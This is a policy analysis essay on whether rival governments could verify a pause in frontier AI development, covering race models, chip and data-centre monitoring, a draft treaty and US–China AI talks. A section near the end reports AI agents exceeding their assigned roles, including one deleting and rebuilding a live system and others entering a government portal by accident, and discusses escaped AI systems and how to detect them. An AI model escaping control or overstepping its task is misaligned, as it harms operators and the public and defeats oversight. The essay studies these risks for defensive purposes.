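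Better monitoring can be dangerous if it reveals too much. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can each give up safety for speed. A team's score is its ability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The less safe the winner is, the more likely a disaster. Suppose there are two teams, each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and giving up all safety raises a team's score as much as going from the lowest ability to the highest. The chance of disaster is then 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's ability, but 67% if both teams know both, because a team that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

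The teams in this model can't agree to pause, so the result applies to races rather than inspections. It still suggests that inspectors should check whether a rival has stopped while learning as little as possible about how capable it is. Governments would want that anyway, to protect their secrets. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite earlier research finding that arms control is rare mainly because the monitoring that proves compliance can also expose a country's secrets. They expect this problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from civilian AI and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. That is doubtful if companies keep developing their most powerful models in the same data centres that serve their customers.

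### The timing condition

Catching a cheat is useful only if there is still time to do something about it:

time to detect + time to respond < time the cheater needs for a decisive lead.

If inspectors need five months to discover a secret training programme and the other side needs two months to restart its own, the pause can deter cheating only if the secret programme would take more than seven months to succeed.

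Gan's model shows why a pause that passes this test at first may fail it later. It has a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its progress at the start comes from picking up the leader's advances, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. A seven-month response is therefore easily fast enough at first.

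But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In the model, their computing power doubles every six months while neither country's best AI system improves. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after 12 months of pause, 7.1 months after 18, and 5.7 months after 24. The seven-month response is barely quick enough at month 18 and too slow at month 24.

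Quicker detection costs more, and each country will pay for monitoring only while the cost is less than what the country gains from the pause. With Gan's payoffs, both countries stay willing to pay until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the pause from starting. If responding takes a month instead of being immediate, both stay willing only until month 14.8.

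Gan stresses that these dates are illustrations, but they raise doubts about long pauses such as the one in Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposal that the paper uses as its test case. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035. The dates also become less favorable to a pause as the rivals become more alike. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for the agreement to start at the standard monitoring cost.

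The follower's incentive to cheat depends on which lead counts as decisive. Gan assumes that a follower that cheats gains something important by overtaking the leader's frozen model, for example because it can use its temporary lead. But in the same simulation, a leader that observes the full 36-month pause and restarts on schedule is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

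### The argument for a conditional pause

Under a conditional pause, each party stops for as long as the others verifiably do. Alaga and Schuett apply this idea to companies. Their scheme assumes that developers would accept safety tests and learn about one another's failed tests. A failed test would give them all the same evidence of danger at once, which might help them agree on the risk.

For governments, the argument has four premises:

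1. Each government expects to do better under a joint pause than in a race.
2. The governments that pause control nearly all the capacity to build dangerous systems.
3. They can keep noticing and answering a breach in time, for as long as the pause lasts.
4. Each can punish a breach, and the others believe that it would.

If all four are true, each government does best by pausing while the others do. Every one of them is open to challenge.

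**Governments may disagree about the risk.** Suppose one believes the shared cost is 30 and the other believes it is 10. The second would cheat on an unmonitored pause, and the first, knowing this, wouldn't enter one. The RAND model leaves this out by giving both countries the same beliefs. However, both governments can comply without agreeing about the risk. With a 58% chance of detection, the less worried government would comply too, so monitoring effectively has to be strong enough to deter that government.

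A government might also want a pause for reasons other than fear of losing control. In Gan's example, two-fifths of what each country gains comes from saved development costs. Katzke and Futerman respond to those who want to race because superintelligence would bring military dominance. If it would, they argue, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished, and whoever controlled the finished system might be able to overpower the democracy that built it.

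A government thinking only of its own survival could still race. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it races, and a 20% chance that its rival will build a system if it holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race. Verification would change that decision only if it lowered the government's estimate for the rival below 10%. The argument for a pause also has little force for a government that expects AI to bring gradual economic growth instead of sudden dominance.

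**Third parties could stay outside.** In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% when nobody knows anyone's ability. Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that the necessary computing power and talent are extremely concentrated. That argument is reasonable for a short pause but weaker for a long one. By Gan's formula, a country outside the agreement and two years behind, with a quarter of the leader's computing power and no access to its discoveries, would catch up with a frozen frontier in about 16 months. The members would have to bring such a country in, limit its supply of chips or restart development before it caught up.

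**A pause lets hardware accumulate.** After two years at Gan's growth rate, both sides would restart with 16 times as much computing power. The most direct remedy is to freeze the number of chips too. In this model, that would stop the pause from becoming harder to sustain over time, but it would hurt everyone who uses those chips for ordinary purposes. A milder remedy is to require both countries to do the same amount of safety research during the pause. This makes the pause more valuable to both, and in Gan's example it keeps them willing to continue until month 25.5.

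The benefit of the research could outweigh the harm from the extra hardware. In Gan's simulation, a two-year joint pause with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. The 7% assumes that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's system. If the other country finishes too, the chance is 79%, compared with 99% without the pause, so a pause that ends in another race may mostly postpone the problem.

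**Threats of sabotage may escalate.** A pause needs some punishment for cheats, and the best-known proposal is sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that superpowers won't tolerate a large disadvantage in AI and will disable any project that threatens them. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It requires no signed agreement, since each side holds back for fear of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that for the standoff to be stable, each side must be able to see the other's projects well enough and to sabotage them.

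Under a deterrence strategy, a government would first use cyberattacks and covert sabotage against a rival's AI projects, and would physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising and certainly better than racing, but they warn that it would be seriously weakened if countries learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs. Only the threat of physical attack would then remain, and a government would have to choose between starting a war and accepting defeat, possibly on uncertain intelligence.

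Supporters of a pause can reply that racing is dangerous in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a war over Taiwan more likely. Supporters can also propose a milder punishment for breaking the pause. In Gan's model, if one side breaks it, the other restarts its own programme, which nobody could mistake for an attack.

That threat has a weakness too, because it works only if the injured party would rather race than stay behind. Shared danger helps countries agree to pause, but too much of it makes the agreement harder to enforce. Gan replaced the risks in the invented payoffs with those from the simulation, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader preferred to keep waiting even if the other side cheated, so the threat didn't deter cheating. After about six months of safety research,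 the risk of racing had fallen enough to make the threat believable, but the pause was then sustainable only until month 10.4.

Governments that conclude these problems can't be solved could prepare for a race instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on resilience and countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI develops. These preparations would be useful with or without a pause, but they wouldn't prevent anyone from losing control of an AI system.

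### Payoffs and beliefs that nobody has measured

None of these models measures what any government wants. Gan says that no evidence guides the national values in the paper. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but the people who would negotiate a pause may believe something quite different.

Small changes to such inputs greatly affect the results. Gan's standard example gives the leader and the follower equal shares of control after a contested race. If the leader would get 60% instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last month in which both would keep the pause falls from month 18.9 to month 2.9. No intelligence agency could estimate the leader's share to within ten percentage points.

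The models also treat each country as a single rational decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American presidents face an election every four years and may choose what helps them win, even if it harms the country in the long run. Chinese leaders also face domestic pressures, which outsiders find harder to observe.

Knowing the correct payoffs wouldn't be enough to predict whether rivals pause. In an assurance game, and in Gan's monitored agreement, both pausing and racing are stable outcomes. Two governments that both preferred to stop could keep racing for years because each expected the other to continue.

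## Monitoring chips, data centres and training runs to verify a pause

Rival governments would find it easier to stop AI development together if each could check that the other had stopped. Most proposals for such checks focus on AI chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, only a few companies can make them, and they are much harder to hide than code or data.

Verifying a pause would take four steps. Each party declares its chips and the sites that hold them. Inspectors confirm the declarations, observe what the declared chips are doing, and search for undeclared chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task similarly in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. They point out that a cheat has to get past only one part of the scheme, so the scheme is about as good as its weakest part.

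### What a limit of 10^25 operations means in chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for checking international agreements. Four of them would ban training runs above a set number of operations. The limit is 10^24 in one proposal, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two.

The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, or 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run at the limit takes about 290,000 chip-days, so a cheat would need 29 days with 10,000 chips, or 290 days with 1,000. Inspectors should allow for a cheat who gets more computation from each chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the chip's peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which cuts the run to about 115,000 chip-days.

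A limit on operations is only a rough limit on capability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues, working with the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^25 operations when the pause begins.

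| Time since the pause began | Operations for the same capability | Chip-days | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 290,000 | 290 days |
| 2 years | 1.25 × 10^24 | 36,000 | 36 days |
| 4 years | 1.6 × 10^23 | 4,500 | 4.5 days |

The estimated halving time ranged from five to 14 months. At five months, the training run needed to reach the same capability would shrink 28-fold in two years instead of eightfold. The estimate covers models only up to 2023, and AI now speeds up some of this research, so the true rate may be higher. A pause could slow it by depriving researchers of large experiments. Either way, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability constant, and they would have to detect smaller and smaller clusters.

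### Declaring chips and confirming the declarations

Owners would declare how many chips they have, where the chips are, and what they use them for. The information about use is by far the most sensitive, because it would cover a model's parameters, data and code.

Inspectors can confirm the number and location of chips fairly simply, by visiting the site, counting the chips, matching the serial numbers and installing cameras that would show anyone removing a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could begin such inspections immediately if they let each other in. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.

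Inspectors can also compare the declared total with production records. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. New chips are therefore relatively easy to track, but older ones are harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If those are H100-class chips, 1% of them would be enough for the 29-day run.

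Chips already go missing through smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, explained that smugglers usually buy chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them to China. Some shipments contain 10,000 chips.

A chip's response time could help to verify its location. In the method Grunewald describes, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s. The weak point is the secret key used to prove the chip's identity, because anyone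 who extracted it could reply from a laptop near the server while the chip was used in another country.

Nvidia already offers tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA (2026) presented as a way for data centre operators to watch and optimise their chips. The software reports each chip's location, power draw, workload and data traffic, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, but it can't switch a chip off. Customers install it themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data.

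On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that the company gave no start date. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips after delivery, but it has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of Epoch's worldwide total.

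Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. On 3 December, an advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing at up to 65%.

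It is unclear how strict the tracking would be. A House committee approved an earlier version of the act by 42 votes to none in March. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that this version mandated location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it didn't force companies to build in tracking technology and accepted some existing business practices instead. The latest version may also let companies comply without built-in tracking, because it includes the words "or inventory monitoring".

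Even strict export tracking would only partly verify a pause. It would help the US government find American chips abroad, but it wouldn't help the Chinese government monitor chips in the United States, and it wouldn't cover chips that Chinese companies make. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a customer can rent it from another continent. The Commerce Department introduced a rule on such remote access in November.

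### Observing what the chips do

During a pause, declared chips would still run existing models for customers, and inspectors would have to distinguish this work from forbidden training on the same machines. The crudest solution is to switch chips off and keep checking that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort, but everyone would lose the AI services they already use.

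Under Shavit's design, chips would keep working while software built into each one saved a fingerprint, at random moments, of the part of the model in its memory. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would then pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and check whether the recorded training runs could have produced them. To cheat, the owner would have to hide the fingerprints on every chip the inspector might pick, or forge a training history that passes the tests.

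Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Shavit assumes a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of about 10^25 operations over 30 days would then occupy some 1,270 of them. Because a few of those would not have saved a fingerprint, a randomly chosen chip has about a one in 8,300 chance of holding evidence. After inspecting *s* chips, the chance of having found nothing is

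(1 − 1/8,300)^*s*,

which falls to 10% when *s* is about 19,000. Repeated every 30 days, that makes 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

This guarantee applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because fingerprints taken before a run reaches the limit can't be used to prove a violation. Inspectors' workload also grows as the limit falls. If the parties cut the limit to an eighth after two years to keep up with better algorithms, they would need around 1,850 inspectors, which governments could still afford. The larger difficulty is that nobody has built the whole system, and many existing chips lack the security features it requires.

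Other designs put the monitoring equipment outside the chip. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure the chips' power use. Inspectors would look for chips working harder than the owner's declared workloads require. Owners could add some of these devices to chips they already have, but the measurements are imprecise. If the sensors couldn't detect a 5% discrepancy at a site with 100,000 chips, the owner could secretly use the equivalent of 5,000 chips and finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in 58 days.

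Limiting data traffic could make much of this measurement unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. A model could still answer users, because its answers are short pieces of text that fit through a slow connection. Training across many groups would be slow, because the groups would have to exchange updates to the whole model, and each update might be a terabyte for a model with 500 billion parameters. Scher and Thiergart think this limit needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. Training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective.

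The most ambitious proposal is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip to record the chip's work or restrict which other chips it can communicate with. Opening the enclosure would destroy the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about devices that tap all the traffic between chips, because engineers would have to redesign the hardware that carries that traffic.

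### Searching for undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. Inspectors can monitor declared chips and track new ones from the factory, but they have to find a hidden site before they can do either there.

Satellites can find large data centres because the heat from their chips requires conspicuous cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about ten megawatts, and a small building with rows of large cooling towers looks unusual. In one test on satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above ten megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to identify because a thousand chips need only the kind of cooling equipment that hospitals and hotels have, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

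Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre's demand stays nearly constant day and night, unlike an office's, but so does demand from a cryptocurrency mine or a cold store. A site with 100 chips uses no more power than many ordinary businesses.

So the 10^25 limit is already at the edge of what satellites can enforce. They would probably miss a developer that broke it by training on 1,000 chips for 290 days, though doing it much faster would require a site large enough for them to notice. Governments can also disguise sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government is trying hard to hide them.

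People may be better at exposing such a site. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them would report it. With 30 people, that falls to 26%. The 1% figure is invented, and a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Automation will also reduce the number of people needed, although someone will still have to build and maintain the data centre.

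In May, the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Officials would have 60 days to open an investigation into a credible report. Such rewards could persuade a smuggler's accountant to come forward, but an engineer in a secret government laboratory would also need a safe way out of the country.

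| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites | In use for research |
| Power records | Large, constant electricity use | Small sites, private generators | Records exist; use for a pause is an idea |
| Supply-chain records | Missing new chips | Chips already sold or smuggled | Partly in use |
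| Chip location checks | Chips in the wrong place | Stolen keys, remote users | Tracking software in use; timed checks demonstrated |
| On-site inspections | False counts, missing chips, tampering | Sites inspectors don't know about | In use for exports; possible soon for a pause |
| Network limits | They prevent large training runs across separate groups of chips | Small runs, training that exchanges little data | Idea using existing technology |
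| Reporting or restricting hardware | Forbidden training on declared chips | Flawed or altered devices, older chips | Some parts on sale; complete systems are an idea |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and false declarations | Small, loyal teams | In use in other fields |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and communications | Well-guarded projects | In use; effectiveness unknown |

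### MIRI's draft treaty, and the cost of better hardware

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these methods in a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. The coalition's intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

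The 16-chip rule supports the ban well at first, because 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. It does much less to enforce the approval requirement, because the same chips would pass 10^22 operations in 18 days. After four years of algorithmic progress at the rate in the table, 16 chips could take about nine months to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms.

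Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will doesn't exist. Their confidence depends on inspectors having continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they reviewed still need years of research, although access can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues likewise expect governments to be able to use whistleblowers and interviews first. They think cheats will probably be able to get round the hardware until researchers make substantial progress.

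Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion. Fitting external devices should be cheaper, but manufacturers might have to produce millions of them. If a pause had to start within a year, governments would have little choice but to send inspectors to data centres.

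### Secrecy and tampering

No government would be comfortable with a rival's inspectors near its best models, so Baker and colleagues propose a jointly guarded computer cluster. The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines that run the tests, while the owner controls what information leaves, so that the inspectors learn little more than "pass" or "fail". Shavit suggests moving the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site so that inspectors don't have to enter the data centre. Britain's AI Security Institute has already used some of the necessary technology to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

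This protects parameters and code reasonably well. It can't hide how much computing power a country has, because inspectors need to know that. The governments would have to decide whether a pause was worth revealing it. Their researchers, at least, seem willing to work on the problem together. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), from a conference with participants from 11 countries, lists certain verification mechanisms among the subjects on which competitors could cooperate.

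Tampering is a harder problem, because the owner can do anything to a chip between inspections. Hardware security also has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. American and Chinese officials would also be unlikely to trust a chip made in the other's country to report on itself.

One reply is that most physical tampering leaves marks, so inspectors who examine enough randomly chosen chips will eventually find some. Another is to use several methods at once. Three independent methods that each have a 30% chance of catching a cheat have a 66% chance together, which is above the 58% needed to deter cheating in the earlier payoff example. This only works if all three can detect the same kind of cheating, and methods that monitor only declared chips won't expose a hidden site.

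### Small runs and research that needs few chips

A cheat could also divide a training run among ten hidden sites with 1,000 chips each. If the connections between the sites were good enough, the run would take little more than 29 days, and each site would be too small for satellites to recognise. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than buildings. If inspectors have followed a chip since it left the factory, they can account for it wherever its owner puts it. Tracking doesn't help with chips that vanished before the agreement began, so starting a registry early would be valuable even if nobody has agreed to a pause.

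Research on algorithms is much harder to check, because it can progress with few chips and sometimes none. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. This is the least convincing part of the treaty, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, and many supporters of a pause would object to governments policing what scientists may study.

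Baker and colleagues accept that governments probably can't prevent a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced systems and gain time to build defences before others catch up. This aim is more realistic than MIRI's, which may require a halt lasting decades. For the first year or two, inspectors would mostly look for thousands of chips. After that, the parties would have to choose between restricting research and accepting a growing chance of having missed something.

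### Looking for escaped systems

Inspectors could confirm that everyone was complying with a pause and still miss an AI system that had escaped its developer. A pause agreement would allow people to run existing models, which takes only one server. The escaped system might be running on a declared chip in a monitored data centre and using a normal amount of power. To find it, an investigator would need to notice strange behaviour within hours rather than months.

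Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose looking for such behaviour with open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information. They interviewed 14 specialists and considered two threats. In the first, an agent escapes and acquires resources. In the second, an organisation deploys an agent legitimately and the agent exceeds its intended role. They give the example of an Amazon coding agent that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

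Researchers have identified 12 kinds of evidence that investigators could use. The most promising is transcripts of odd or deceptive AI behaviour that users post online, which the researchers rate highly for both feasibility and value. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already used such transcripts to document hundreds of incidents. Investigators could also search public records of internet addresses and security certificates for unexpected copies of a system, or compare what an agent tells its operators with what it does.

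Bollinger and colleagues put particular weight on traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models. An agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of these companies every time it reasons. This traffic is worth monitoring, but the companies can see it much better than outsiders can. An escaped open-weight model running on its own server wouldn't need to contact them. They also claim that outsiders can monitor the main kinds of evidence without the developers' cooperation, yet they rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected copies as "low" unless a regulator provides access.

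The paper acknowledges that public information can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. For example, the public didn't learn of the Medicare breach for three months. Mandatory incident reports could supply some of the private evidence that outsiders lack. The paper recommends an international monitoring body, independent of AI developers, that would combine public information with data from companies and governments. Philanthropists could fund its first stage now.

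Knowing who is renting a server and who is paying for it would help investigators looking into either secret training runs or escaped AI systems. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require cloud companies to check their customers' identities.

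## Agreements between states: the record on AI and on earlier technologies

By early December 2026, no two governments had agreed to halt or slow AI development. Inspectors could start counting chips fairly soon, but they have no such agreement to check. The closest thing is an understanding between the United States and China to discuss AI's risks and warn each other about serious incidents, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

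### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed, and Asia Society blamed this mainly on their staffing.

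Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Little happened at first. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. In September, the United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The two governments adopted the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington that month.

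Each government published its own version. The American one is in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, quotes both versions.

| | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of them |
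| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The difference in names is cosmetic. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", without adopting it. Both texts leave out more important details. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count,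 and who would be at each end of the channel.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the talks with China, described them on 10 November at a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations gala in New York, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes these passages. Mint reported that Bessent also said neither country should have illusions about their differences.

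Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

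Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", a new position for him. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first description would cover a drone choosing its own target in a minor skirmish, but the second might not. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to the American broadcaster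 VOA, so nobody can check which description is right.

### Does the incident channel work?

On 16 November, 52 days after the announcement, the mechanism was not yet operational and the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither government is known to have announced since then that the mechanism is working. Trump and Xi have another chance to settle the details at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

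A working channel between Washington and Beijing could be valuable if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked how either government would convince the other in that case that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents have already entered an Australian government portal by accident. If the portal had been Chinese, American officials would have wanted to explain quickly.

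But officials could explain only what they knew. OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn of the Australian breach, and no federal law would have required it to tell the US government. What American officials can share through the channel therefore depends on companies noticing their own incidents and choosing to report them. Officials also have to answer when the other side calls, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

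The talks may also be useful to the United States as a view of China's progress and vulnerabilities, as Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, argued in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (quoted in Chow, 2026). This is a sensible reason for Washington to attend, but it also encourages Beijing to tell its delegates to say very little.

### Both governments oppose slowing down

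In September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). According to VOA, he said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, but added that "we have to watch it". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his opposition to regulation with Xi's emphasis on human control.

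The contrast is real, but Xi has not offered to slow down either. When Amodei called for pacing AI development in September, Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" meant to give America the advantage. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage. Each government suspected that the other would gain from a slowdown. That suspicion makes cooperation harder in an assurance game, where each side will slow down only if it expects the other to do the same.

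Experts in both countries have modest expectations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that limits on releasing models could come only after the two countries had gradually built confidence. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow steps, including a channel for incidents.

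### Summits and the United Nations

Other governments have made broader promises, though none amounts to a pause. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals on thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, and 16 companies promised to write safety frameworks. China didn't sign the countries' statement. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without agreed thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its main declaration.

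In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is a use or behaviour that every government would prohibit, such as AI systems copying themselves without human permission. The organisers suggested several but left the choice to governments. Days after the call, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts at "centralized control and global governance of AI". With less than a month left before the deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

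The UN General Assembly has created the scientific panel that analysed the Hugging Face incident and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views. Both can inform governments but can't give them orders. On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on AI's risks. The Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

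### Four earlier attempts at restraint

Since there is no AI pause between states to study, the best available evidence comes from other technologies.

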